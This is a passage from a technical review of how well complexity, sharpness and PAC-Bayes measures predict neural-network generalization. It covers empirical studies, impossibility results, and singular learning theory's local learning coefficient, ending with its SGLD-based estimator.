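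All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each got every usable pair wrong in at least one environment. But the robust sign-error is a maximum over environments, so it cannot distinguish a measure that fails in one environment from one that fails in all of them. The grid contains 16,000 environments before filtering, counting each change in both directions. The 90th percentile of the sign-errors and the results for single hyperparameters are more informative.

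The effect of training-set size on the generalization gap was the easiest to predict, and most measures predicted it correctly. But some products of Frobenius norms rose with more data while the gap fell, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

The effect of depth was much harder to predict, and many measures failed in most of the depth environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better in some of them. For example, the magnitude-aware flatness measure 1/σ′² predicted the change from depth 3 to depth 4 well but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all of its failures came from CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, the path norm predicted every change in depth correctly.

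The results for depth on CIFAR-10 contradict those of 2019, when Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted the effect of depth very well. Here, no measure did much better than chance on average. The two pools of networks differ in their hyperparameter ranges, and most of the 2019 networks used dropout. As in 2019, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes flatness measures did well on average, and the spectral norms did badly.

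The severity of the test also depends on how finely the environments are divided. In a coarser version, a single environment contains, for example, every change from depth 2 to depth 3, whatever the other hyperparameters are. The maximum sign-error then falls well below 1 for some measures, including 1/σ′² and the path norm divided by the margin. These measures correctly predict the typical effect of a given change but fail for particular combinations of the other hyperparameters.

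Dziugaite and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the gap. For each measure, they fitted one straight line that minimized the largest error over all 1,000 hyperparameter settings. Many measures predicted the gap better than a constant guess, and the path-norm and PAC-Bayes flatness measures were again among the best. So a measure can fail at ranking and still be related to generalization. As in 2019, the networks made almost no training errors, so the gap in error nearly equaled the test error.

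### Limits on tight bounds

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound in a broad class can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true population loss for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. These bounds add a complexity term C to the training loss, and C may depend only on the learned function and the training set. Poor proofs may explain some of the poor predictions, but better mathematics cannot produce a complexity measure of this kind that gives the right number for every network.

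Such a bound must be either invalid or very loose in some cases. Suppose that it is always valid and that the data follow some true function exactly. If there are too few examples to learn from, an algorithm that returns the function with the lowest C among all those with zero training error will have a large error on some distributions. Because the bound is valid, the function it returns must then have a large C. The true function also has zero training error, so its C is at least as large, yet its real error is zero. The bound is therefore very loose for any algorithm that returns the true function.

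The formal result shows that the problem extends beyond one contrived algorithm. If the VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples, as it is for large neural networks, any estimate of the population error from the learned function and the training set will be off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

Knowing the algorithm can make population error easier to estimate. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same function, its training error is a very good estimate of its population error. But Gastpar and colleagues also proved that if an algorithm can learn a rich enough set of functions, no bound for it is tight for all distributions. One example is parity functions, which output whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of the input bits is odd. If an algorithm can learn a suitable set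 of these functions, no estimate of its population error is reliably accurate to within 1/4.

Gastpar and colleagues say the first theorem covers published bounds based on spectral norms, Frobenius norms, path norms and PAC-Bayes flatness, but acknowledge that other researchers disagree. By the same reasoning, a bound built from the estimated LLC could not be uniformly tight either, since the estimate uses only the trained weights and the training data.

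The theorem matters less for prediction than for guarantees, because a loose bound can still rank networks correctly. It also counts all combinations of algorithm and distribution, most of which are very different from stochastic gradient descent on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that future bounds should rest on assumptions about specific algorithms and distributions.

### Sharpness in vision transformers

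The sharpness measures that did best in 2019 had been tested on small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether sharpness also predicts generalization in larger and more recent networks, mostly transformers. They used Kwon and colleagues' adaptive sharpness, which scales the perturbation of each weight by the weight's size and so avoids the rescaling problem.

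Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the outputs. If a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its final layer by a constant above 1 pushes both the cross-entropy and the sharpness toward zero without changing any prediction. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also computed sharpness after dividing each output vector by its standard deviation across classes.

They made the task easier than Jiang and colleagues had by comparing only networks with the same architecture and training set. The argument for flatness concerns the shape of a single loss surface, and changing the depth or width produces a different surface. However, they allowed data augmentation, which the 2019 study had excluded.

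One of their tests used 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The networks differed in dropout, weight decay, the strength of data augmentation, and stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. The rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, with or without the correction for output scale.

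The study also covered networks trained on CIFAR-10 and pretrained image and language models that the researchers fine-tuned. Overall, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. A higher learning rate can go with better or worse generalization depending on the task, so sharpness can appear to predict generalization well in one experiment and poorly in another. In several cases, sharper networks had lower error on data from a different distribution than the training set.

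### Two large tests from 2026

*Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2019 approach with more architectures and with test data from shifted distributions. Cheng and colleagues examined whether two measures together can succeed where each fails alone. None of the four experimental studies in the table includes the LLC.

| Study | What varied | Target | Own measure tested |
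|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and colleagues | Learning rate, depth, width, training-set size, dataset | Gap in error | No |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, ImageNet test | Dropout, stochastic depth, weight decay, augmentation | Test error | No |
| Nakai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 tests | Learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay, optimizer; also depth and width in one architecture | Gap in accuracy | No |
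| Cheng and colleagues | Learning rate, batch size, weight decay, momentum | Gap in loss | Yes, the function norm |

### Generalization measures under distribution shift

Nakai and colleagues trained networks with more than 10,000 hyperparameter configurations and computed over 40 measures. For CIFAR-10 they used a small convolutional network, a residual network, and a design like the one in the earlier studies. Their target was the difference between training and test accuracy, first on ordinary test images and then on corrupted or perturbed versions of them.

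Each CIFAR-10 network trained for 100 passes through the data, regardless of the loss it had reached. Jiang and colleagues had avoided this design because the training loss alone can then predict generalization, and the new results support their concern. Nakai and colleagues computed the 2019 conditional mutual information score for a limited set of cases. On ordinary test images, the cross-entropy loss scored highest, at 0.064, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common sharpness measure, scored 0.032.

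The loss did not keep this advantage on the altered images, where it scored only 0.009. A sharpness measure scored highest there, with 0.046 on corrupted images and 0.074 on perturbed ones, but it had scored only 0.001 on ordinary images. This measure is the largest rise in loss per unit of perturbation across several perturbation sizes.

The rank correlations showed a similar pattern. Many sharpness measures correlated positively with the gap on ordinary images, and often more strongly with the gap on altered ones. Many norm and margin measures correlated negatively with both, as in 2019. Measures based on gradients, calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy) or information criteria had weak correlations of mixed sign on ordinary images but mostly positive ones on altered images.

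The sign-errors that Nakai and colleagues report for one architecture contradict Dziugaite and colleagues' finding that norm-based measures performed best when the learning rate changed. Nakai and colleagues found that most measures did badly under that change, and the few that did better on ordinary images used sharpness, gradients or calibration. Norms did comparatively well only when weight decay changed, a hyperparameter that the 2020 grid did not contain.

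### A reversal in fine-tuned networks

Nakai and colleagues also fine-tuned a residual network pretrained on ImageNet classification. They used PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. Each run held out one of a dataset's four domains and trained on the other three. The table gives the average rank correlation of several measures with the gap, both on new images from the training domains and on the held-out domain.

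| Measure | PACS, same domains | PACS, unseen domain | VLCS, same domains | VLCS, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | −0.553 | −0.318 | −0.318 | −0.318 |
| Gradient variance | −0.636 | −0.326 | −0.409 | −0.303 |
| Takeuchi penalty | −0.561 | −0.265 | −0.409 | −0.273 |
| Sharpness over several perturbation sizes | 0.311 | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.121 |
| Distance from initialization | 0.553 | 0.227 | 0.409 | 0.318 |

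The sharper of two networks, as measured by the Hessian eigenvalue, usually had the smaller generalization gap, which is the opposite of what the flatness hypothesis predicts. Distance from initialization, which failed as a predictor on CIFAR-10 in 2019, is one of the best predictors here. Nakai and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already lies in a broad, flat region, and that adapting to a new task may require a sharper minimum within it.

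The learning rate offers a simpler explanation. These experiments varied only the learning rate and the weight decay, with 12 networks for each held-out domain. Within the PACS training domains, the correlation between distance from initialization and the gap is 0.833 when only the learning rate changes and −0.083 when only the weight decay changes. For the Hessian eigenvalue, the correlations are −0.639 and −0.083. Higher learning rates probably moved the weights farther from their pretrained values and into flatter regions, and also widened the gap. Any quantity that responds to the learning rate would then correlate with the gap, as Andriushchenko and colleagues had warned.

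The Takeuchi penalty in the table comes from Takeuchi's information criterion, a 1976 method for comparing statistical models. Older criteria penalize a model for its number of parameters. Takeuchi's penalty measures the spread of the gradients across examples relative to the curvature of the loss, and it equals the parameter count if the model is regular and correct. Nakai and colleagues approximated it using only the diagonals of the gradient and curvature matrices. The penalty's mutual information score on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 0.042, was among the highest, but its correlations on PACS and VLCS were negative, so it is no more stable than sharpness.

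The measure closest to the LLC in this study is the penalty term of WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, which Watanabe derived from singular learning theory. To compute the penalty, one draws many sets of weights from the posterior, takes the variance of each training label's log-probability across them, and doubles the sum of these variances. Instead of sampling from a posterior around each network, Nakai and colleagues switched off random units if the network used dropout and added noise to the weights if it did not. The resulting penalty scored 0.018 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On PACS and VLCS, its correlations were all exactly zero, as were those of the parameter count, which suggests that the computed penalty did not vary between networks. These results are therefore weak evidence about how well a careful estimate from singular learning theory would predict generalization.

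In a small test on the language model DistilGPT2, correlations with the generalization gap again differed in sign depending on which hyperparameter was varied. The inverse margin had an average correlation of 0.450 when the learning rate changed and −0.726 when the batch size changed. No measure had an overall correlation much stronger than 0.30 in either direction.

### Sharpness and complexity in pairs

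In 2019, adding a norm to a sharpness measure hardly improved its predictions. Cheng and colleagues paired each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures, and kept the two numbers separate to avoid losing information by combining them in a fixed formula.

Two of the sharpness measures are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, both corrected for the sizes of the weights. These describe the loss surface infinitesimally close to the trained network, while the other two describe it at a finite distance. To compute the finite-scale trace, one adds Gaussian noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of σ times the weight's size, and divides the average rise in loss by σ². As σ goes to zero, the result approaches half the corrected Hessian trace. The main experiments used σ = 0.5, which is a large perturbation.

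The complexity measures are the parameter norm, the path norm, the product of spectral norms, and a new one that Cheng and colleagues call the function norm. The function norm is the square root of the sum of the squared outputs on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's average output. It depends only on the network's outputs, so rescaling the weights without changing the function does not change it.

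The distance at which sharpness was measured made a large difference. Among residual networks without batch normalization, the ordinary trace put 63% of pairs in the wrong order, which is worse than chance, while the finite-scale trace misordered only 19%. Among vision transformers, the ordinary trace misordered 85% of pairs and the finite-scale trace 27%. Using the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace usually mattered less. Estimating the LLC also involves sampling weights at a finite distance from the trained network, so its predictions may depend on that distance too.

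To test two measures together, Cheng and colleagues looked only at pairs of networks in which one network is lower on both measures. The contradiction rate is the percentage of these pairs in which that network still has the larger generalization gap. For the finite-scale trace and the function norm together, the rate was in the low single digits in most settings, which looks far better than either measure alone.

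However, the rate for two measures excludes every pair on which they disagree, while the rate for one measure counts all pairs. The share of excluded pairs, u, follows from the published figures. Exactly one measure is wrong on each excluded pair, so the two single rates add up to u + 2c(1 − u), where c is the joint contradiction rate. The table gives u, along with R², the share of the variation in the gap that a linear fit explains.

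| Networks | Finite-scale trace, wrong pairs | Function norm, wrong pairs | Joint contradiction rate | Pairs left out (u) | R², better single measure | R², both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% | 37% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| VGG13 | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% | 42% | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ResNet18, no normalization | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% | 33% | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| WideResNet | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% | 14% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
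| Vision transformer | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 24% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WideResNet, no normalization | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 34% | 0.28 | 0.32 |

For ResNet18, the joint error rate of 1.5% covers only 63% of the pairs. Guessing at random on the rest would give an overall error of 19.5%, which is the average of the two measures' separate error rates and worse than the finite-scale trace alone. A low joint error rate therefore does not show that the second measure adds anything.

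The linear fits are better evidence because they use every network. Adding a second predictor can never lower R² on the data used for the fit, but for VGG13 it raised R² from 0.82 to 0.97 across 34 networks, which is too large a rise to be chance. The second measure added almost nothing for the vision transformer. For WideResNet without normalization, the two measures explained little, either separately or together.

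The single measures did well compared with those Jiang and colleagues tested in 2019. A contradiction rate of 13.3% corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.73, and the best measure in the 2019 study reached 0.48. But each population here has a single architecture, at most 58 networks, and far fewer sources of variation. When Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, the finite-scale trace had a contradiction rate of 29.9% with the parameter norm and 2.1% with the function norm.

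That result favors their own measure, but the choice of target may have helped it. Cheng and colleagues kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, so their gap in loss is almost the same as the test loss. When a network misclassifies an image, the cross-entropy is roughly the amount by which the wrong class outscores the correct one, which grows with the scale of the outputs. The function norm measures that scale, so it could predict the test loss partly because it reflects how much loss each mistake adds, even if it carried no information about the number of mistakes. Using the gap in error as the target would remove this effect, because multiplying the outputs by a positive constant changes no predicted class.

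## What singular learning theory says the learning coefficient predicts

The theorems behind the learning coefficient λ describe a Bayesian learner, which averages the predictions of many weight settings instead of choosing one. Watanabe derived formulas for this learner's test and training loss as the number of training examples, n, grows. In these formulas, λ determines how far the test loss is above the best loss the model can reach. A second quantity, the singular fluctuation ν, determines the generalization gap.

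### The free energy

A Bayesian learner averages predicted probabilities across parameters w, weighting each w in proportion to its prior density times the probability it assigns to the training data. This weighting is a Gibbs posterior whose loss is the negative log-probability.

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together give to the training data:

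F = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Here Lₙ is the training loss and φ is the prior density. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives its expected value for large n:

E[F] ≈ nL₀ + λ log n − (k − 1) log log n + constant

L₀ is the lowest population loss the model can reach, and k is the multiplicity from the volume formula. This λ is the global learning coefficient, not the local one.

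The λ log n term comes from the volume formula. Once nL₀ is set aside, weights contribute noticeably to the integral only if their population loss is within about 1/n of L₀. The volume of these weights is roughly proportional to (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n. In a regular model with d parameters, the term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which is a standard tool for choosing between models. Watanabe also proved, in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), that an average over a modified posterior has the same expansion, so λ can be estimated without knowing the true distribution.

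Lau and colleagues apply the expansion to a small region around a local minimum w\*, where the free energy is about nL(w\*) + λ(w\*) log n. Regions with lower free energy hold more of the posterior. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.100 and a coefficient of 1,000, while region B has a loss of 0.095 and a coefficient of 2,000. With 50,000 examples, A's higher loss adds 250 to its free energy relative to B, but B's higher coefficient adds about 10,800 to its free energy relative to A, so A holds more of the posterior even though B fits better. If we ignore the constants, B has the lower free energy only above about 3 million examples.

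### From free energy to test loss

The probability of n + 1 examples, divided by the probability of the first n, is the probability that the learner gives to the next example. The expected loss on a new example is therefore the expected increase in free energy when one more example arrives. The term nL₀ increases by L₀, and λ log n increases by λ log((n + 1)/n), which is about λ/n. This suggests the law that Watanabe proves by a separate argument:

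expected test loss ≈ L₀ + λ/n

With n = 50,000 and λ = 2,500, the excess is 0.05 nats, so if L₀ is 0.30, the expected test loss is 0.35. Doubling the data with the same λ would lower it to 0.325. A regular model with 5,000 parameters would have the same excess. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives the next term, −(k − 1)/(n log n), for models that contain the true distribution. For k = 2, this term lowers the loss in the example by only 0.000002.

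The law gives an average over training sets, so the loss for any one training set can be higher or lower. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) compares this variation with that of leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from all the others. The paper subtracts the loss of the best weights on new data from the test loss, and the loss of the same weights on the training data from the cross-validation loss. The two excess losses add up to 2λ/n, apart from smaller terms. So when the cross-validation excess is below its average, the test excess is above its average.

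### The gap depends on the singular fluctuation

The training loss of the same averaged prediction has a companion formula:

expected training loss ≈ L₀ + (λ − 2ν)/n

Subtracting the expected training loss from the expected test loss cancels L₀ and λ, leaving a gap of 2ν/n. In the limit of large n, ν is half the expected sum of the variances of each training example's log-probability across the posterior. A high ν means that plausible weight settings assign different probabilities to the training examples.

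The table uses the same n, λ and L₀ as before, with three invented values of ν.

| ν | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

If the model is regular and some setting of its weights reproduces the true distribution exactly (the realizable case), λ and ν both equal d/2. The excess test loss is then d/(2n) and the gap is d/n.

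λ and ν can differ even in a one-parameter model. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance fixed at 1, while the data have variance s². With a flat prior, direct calculation gives, to leading order, an excess test loss of 1/(2n) and a gap between test and training loss of s²/n. So λ is 1/2 for any s², while ν is s²/2. Raising the true variance from 1 to 4 quadruples the gap without changing λ.

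For regular models in general, λ stays at d/2 when the model is wrong, and 2ν becomes the Takeuchi penalty that Nakai and colleagues tested, which is the trace of IJ⁻¹ for gradient spread I and population-loss Hessian J. (The 2010 paper prints the trace as the value of ν itself, but a factor of one half is needed to match its own value of d/2 for realizable models.)

The penalty in WAIC, another measure that Nakai and colleagues tested, also estimates the gap. Watanabe adds the summed variances, divided by n, to the training loss, and proves that this total matches the test loss on average, up to terms smaller than 1/n. The summed variances estimate 2ν rather than λ, so the weak results for that penalty are little evidence of how well λ would have done.

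This matters when comparing λ with the older measures, because researchers judged most of those by the generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues also trained every network to the same training loss. For Bayesian learners with equal training loss, the expected test loss is that loss plus 2ν/n, so λ would rank them correctly only to the extent that it rises and falls with ν.

### From a Bayesian average to a trained network

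Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produces a single set of weights. Watanabe's formulas also cover two predictors that use a single set: a random draw from the posterior, and the maximum likelihood estimate, which has the lowest possible training loss. A random function describes the sampling noise in the training loss, and M in the table is the expected maximum of that function's square over all optimal weights.

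| Predictor | Test loss above L₀ | Gap | Both in a regular, realizable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | λ/n | 2ν/n | d/(2n) and d/n |
| One random draw from the posterior | (λ + ν)/n | 2ν/n | d/n and d/n |
| Maximum likelihood | M/(2n) | M/n | d/(2n) and d/n |

For a random draw from the posterior, the excess test loss depends on both λ and ν. For maximum likelihood, it does not depend on λ, and in singular models the test loss is higher than for the Bayesian average. A network trained by SGD may resemble either case or neither, because training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Lau and colleagues expect the coefficient to be useful beyond Bayesian learning, but say it is unknown whether its connection with generalization still holds there.

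Even for a Bayesian average, λ alone determines the excess test loss only if the posterior gives the data its standard weight (β = 1). Multiplying the log-probabilities by an inverse temperature β changes the excess to ((λ − ν)/β + ν)/n, where ν also depends on β. The gap between test and training loss is still 2ν/n.

The theorems also require that the examples be independent draws from one distribution, that the weights lie in a bounded region, and that the loss be analytic, meaning a power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks violate the analyticity condition because each unit has a kink. The theorems further require relatively finite variance, which concerns the difference between an example's loss at w and its loss at the best weights. The average square of this difference must be at most a constant times its mean, so weights that are nearly optimal on average must also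 be nearly optimal on individual examples. Realizable models and regular models satisfy this condition automatically. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether networks trained on real data do.

It is also hard to say how large n must be for the formula to hold. In general λ is at most d/2, which for a network with d = 10 million parameters and n = 50,000 examples allows an excess loss of 100 nats. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.30 nats, so the formula can be relevant to such a network only if λ is far below d/2. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a post on singular learning theory (SLT), says that the theory is exact for large enough n, but that its errors at finite n could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

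The global λ is the lowest value among all the optimal weights, but a trained network may be near weights with a higher coefficient or near a local minimum with a higher loss. Lau and colleagues treat the ball around w\* as a small model with its own prior. If the conditions hold inside the ball, λ(w\*)/n is the expected excess over L(w\*), the population loss at that minimum, rather than over the global minimum loss. Suppose n is 50,000 and two networks have local coefficients of 2,000 and 3,000. The first network's expected excess is 0.02 nats lower, but if its L(w\*) is 0.03 higher, it will still have the higher expected test loss. This result also requires a prior fixed before seeing the data, but researchers center the ball on weights that training has already fitted to the data.

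The λ/n law describes what happens as a Bayesian learner receives more data, where n is the number of training examples. During a training run, n stays fixed while the weights change, so the law does not predict how the test loss and the LLC change together from one checkpoint to the next.

### A PAC-Bayes bound with λ in it

Wang and Yang address part of the finite-n problem by proving a PAC-Bayes bound that contains λ. They study a Gibbs posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−ωnLₙ(w)), where ω > 0 controls how strongly the data count. The loss no longer has to be a log-probability. They bound the posterior average of R(w), the population loss at w minus the lowest population loss in the model. The result therefore concerns excess test loss, as Watanabe's law does, and not the generalization gap.

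Their main assumption resembles relatively finite variance. Let X be an example's loss at w minus its loss at the best weights, so that R(w) is the mean of X. For some constant v and every sufficiently small t, positive or negative,

E[exp(t(X − R(w)))] ≤ exp(t² v R(w) / 2)

This bounds the variance of X by vR(w) and limits how often X takes extreme values. Wang and Yang verify the assumption for squared loss when the predictions are bounded and the noise has light tails. They also verify it near the best function for two-class problems with logistic loss, provided that the outputs are bounded and each label has at least some fixed minimum probability for every input. Clear photographs of cats and dogs would fail the last condition because their labels are practically certain.

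The usual PAC-Bayes argument bounds the population excess under the Gibbs posterior from above by the training excess under a distribution Q, plus a term proportional to the divergence D(Q‖P) from the prior P. Choosing Q to minimize this bound turns it into a free energy that contains the training loss. The volume formula does not apply directly to this free energy because the coefficient λ describes the population loss. Watanabe's theory relates the two losses with a large-sample argument, which leaves a random remainder whose size at a given n is unknown.

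Wang and Yang also use the inequality in the opposite direction. For any Q chosen without looking at the data, the training excess under Q is at most (1 + ωv/2) times the population excess, plus another divergence term. Substituting this into the first bound removes the training loss from the right-hand side. They then choose Q proportional to the prior times exp(−anR(w)), where a = (1 + ωv/2)ω/2. The remaining terms combine into −log ∫ exp(−anR(w)) φ(w) dw, a free energy without sampling noise. This equals λ log n plus smaller terms by the volume formula.

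The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average of R(w) ≤ 2 / [(1 − ωv/2) ω n] · [λ log n − (k − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C]

C does not depend on n. It does depend on the prior, v and ω, and the general theorem gives no value for it.

The bound shows that PAC-Bayes and the learning coefficient are compatible. In a regular model, keeping the excess loss near 1/n requires specifying each weight to a precision of about 1/√n. This adds ½ log n nats per weight to the divergence from a fixed prior, or (d/2) log n for all d weights. Directions in which the loss doesn't change don't require this precision and add nothing. So the best choice of Q has a divergence of roughly λ log n. The bound also shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of McAllester's inequality.

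The constants, however, make the bound very loose. The factor in front is smallest when ω = 1/v, where it equals 4v/n. For squared loss with predictions between −1 and 1 and a noise parameter of 1, Wang and Yang's formula gives v = 36. With n = 50,000 and λ = 2,500, the λ log n term alone adds about 78 to the bound, although the excess loss cannot exceed 4. This term stays above 4 until n reaches about 1.3 million. Watanabe's result for a random draw from the posterior has no factor of log n, so the factor here probably comes from the method of proof.

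### Matrix completion and ReLU networks

In matrix completion, the task is to recover a large matrix from noisy observations of some of its entries, for example users' ratings of products. Wang and Yang write the estimate as the product of a d₁ × H matrix and an H × d₂ matrix, while the true matrix has a lower rank r. If H is at most d₁ − d₂ + r, the learning coefficient is

λ = (Hd₂ − Hr + d₁r) / 2

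For 1,000 users, 50 products, H = 10 and a true rank of 2, this gives λ = 1,240. The two factors contain 10,500 numbers, so d/2 is 5,250. If the true rank were 8, λ would be 4,210 for the same model. Unlike a parameter count, the coefficient therefore depends on the distribution that generated the data.

Wang and Yang bound the growth of the constant for this problem, but the size of the bound weakens the result. Part of the bound is of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. In the example, H²(d₁ + d₂) is 105,000 before the logarithm, while λ log n is about 17,000 at a million observations. The unknown numerical factor in the bound could change this comparison, but λ log n may dominate only when n is enormous.

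The example with ReLU networks assumes that a small ReLU network generates the data, apart from noise, and that the network being trained is large enough to contain it. Nagayasu and Watanabe proved in 2023 that λ is then at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If that smallest network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output, it has 61 parameters, so λ is at most 30.5. This limit stays the same even if the network being trained has 1,000 hidden units and therefore 12,001 parameters.

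This result would explain how a model with many more parameters than it needs can still learn from a moderate amount of data. But it doesn't give a numerical bound for an image classifier trained by SGD, because nobody knows the smallest network that would label photographs correctly, or whether any finite network would do so exactly. The theorem also concerns the average over a Gibbs posterior, and the constant C₂ in its ReLU version has no stated value. An LLC estimate at the trained weights would not supply the missing number, because the λ in the bound is global.

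### Skalse's objection

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. Many functions fit any training set, and most of them do badly on new data. An explanation has to show why training finds functions that generalize, which Skalse takes to be the simple ones. Singular learning theory shows that a Bayesian learner favors weights with low learning coefficients, but the mathematics does not guarantee that those weights correspond to simple functions.

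The post illustrates this with a degree-4 polynomial that has 15 parameters. The x⁴ coefficient is a single parameter, the x³ coefficient is a product of two, and so on up to the constant term, a product of five. The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. He concludes that the learner will be biased towards x⁴ over the simpler constant function.

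The example doesn't work as stated, because λ is 5/2 for 1, x⁴ and every other polynomial in the model. In Watanabe's review, the learning coefficients of losses with separate parameters add when the losses are added, and the smallest one applies when the losses are multiplied. For data with enough different inputs, the excess squared error is comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the polynomial's five coefficients. Each of these errors contributes 1/2 to λ, whether the polynomial coefficient's true value is zero or not. The multiplicity does differ, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant function, so the volume of weights near x⁴ is larger by a logarithmic factor but shrinks with the same exponent.

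The general objection still holds after this correction. The single-weight model of Lau and colleagues, described earlier, has a lower coefficient for a random lookup table than for the identity function. They wrote it partly in response to Skalse, and they agree that a bias toward low LLC would not by itself explain a bias toward simple functions. They hope that the weights of a real network work more like source code than like tuning constants, which might tie a low LLC to simplicity in some broader sense.

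Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's coauthors, replied to Skalse by separating two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalize at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about large n, relatively finite variance, and the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Murfet said the theory leaves this unanswered but reduces it to a question about the quantities, including λ and ν, that determine the test loss of a random draw from the posterior. Skalse accepted this as an accurate statement of the criticism.

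*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* disputes Skalse's claim that the theory ignores how parameters map to functions. Foré argues that the coefficient depends on that map, the prior and the true distribution, and that λ/n is a genuine result about generalization in Bayesian learning. He concedes that most people train networks differently and care about other kinds of generalization error.

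Another commenter argued that when a narrow network generates the data, a wider network trained on them has spare units whose weights can vary freely, so λ is lower for simple targets. The ReLU result that Wang and Yang use makes a version of this argument precise. Skalse replied that the argument assumes the world resembles a small neural network. That assumption may well be true, and Skalse expects low coefficients to go with simplicity in real networks, but the assumption doesn't follow from singular learning theory.

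The participants also disagreed about how closely SGD resembles Bayesian sampling. Skalse considered the two similar enough in practice that the difference is not a serious problem. Murfet thought the difference was larger, and one commenter called it much more important than many people realize, citing networks that sometimes memorize modular addition when a general solution is available.

To predict generalization, rather than explain it, λ only has to vary with test loss among the networks being compared. It does not have to measure simplicity in any absolute sense. But both functions fit the data point (1, 1) perfectly, and which of them has the lower test loss depends on the true function. In the theory, that difference is in the population loss L(w\*), not in the term λ(w\*)/n that is added to it.

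## The LLC estimator beside PAC-Bayes flatness

The LLC values that researchers report for trained networks are estimates from the training loss. Lau and colleagues perturb the trained weights w\* at random, average the training loss Lₙ over the perturbed networks, and compute

λ̂ = nβ · (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w\*)), with β = 1/log n

where n is the number of training examples and E is the average over the perturbed weights w. For n = 50,000, nβ is about 4,620, so an average rise in loss of 0.2 gives an estimate of about 924. Expected sharpness, the flatness term in the PAC-Bayes bound, is also an average rise in training loss under random perturbation. Apart from the factor nβ, the difference lies in how one draws the perturbations.

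### From the free energy to a sampler

The formula comes from the expansion of the free energy F of a small ball around w\*, which rearranges to λ ≈ (F − nLₙ(w\*))/log n. F is too hard to compute for a neural network, but the average of nLₙ under the Gibbs posterior with β = 1/log n from Watanabe's 2012 paper has the same leading terms. A sampler can estimate that average, and substituting it for F gives the estimator.

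The low β reduces the effect of sampling noise in the training loss. At β = 1, the formulas for a random draw from the posterior imply that the same expression would estimate λ − ν instead of λ. Even at the lower β, a random term in Lau and colleagues' expansion shifts the estimate by roughly √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 7 when λ is 1,000 and n is 50,000.

It is awkward to confine a sampler to a ball, so Lau and colleagues replace the boundary with a Gaussian pull toward w\*. They draw weights with density proportional to

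exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

where γ is the strength of the pull. They conjecture that this leaves the coefficient unchanged under certain conditions on γ, but they have not proved it or worked out the conditions.

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights w\*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss Lₘ on a random minibatch, and change the weights by (η/2) · (−nβ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w\* − w)) plus Gaussian noise of variance η, where η is the step size.
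3. Repeat this thousands of times, recording the minibatch loss at each step.
4. Discard the early steps, during which the loss is still rising. Average the rest, subtract Lₙ(w\*), and multiply by nβ.

### Gibbs noise and Gaussian noise

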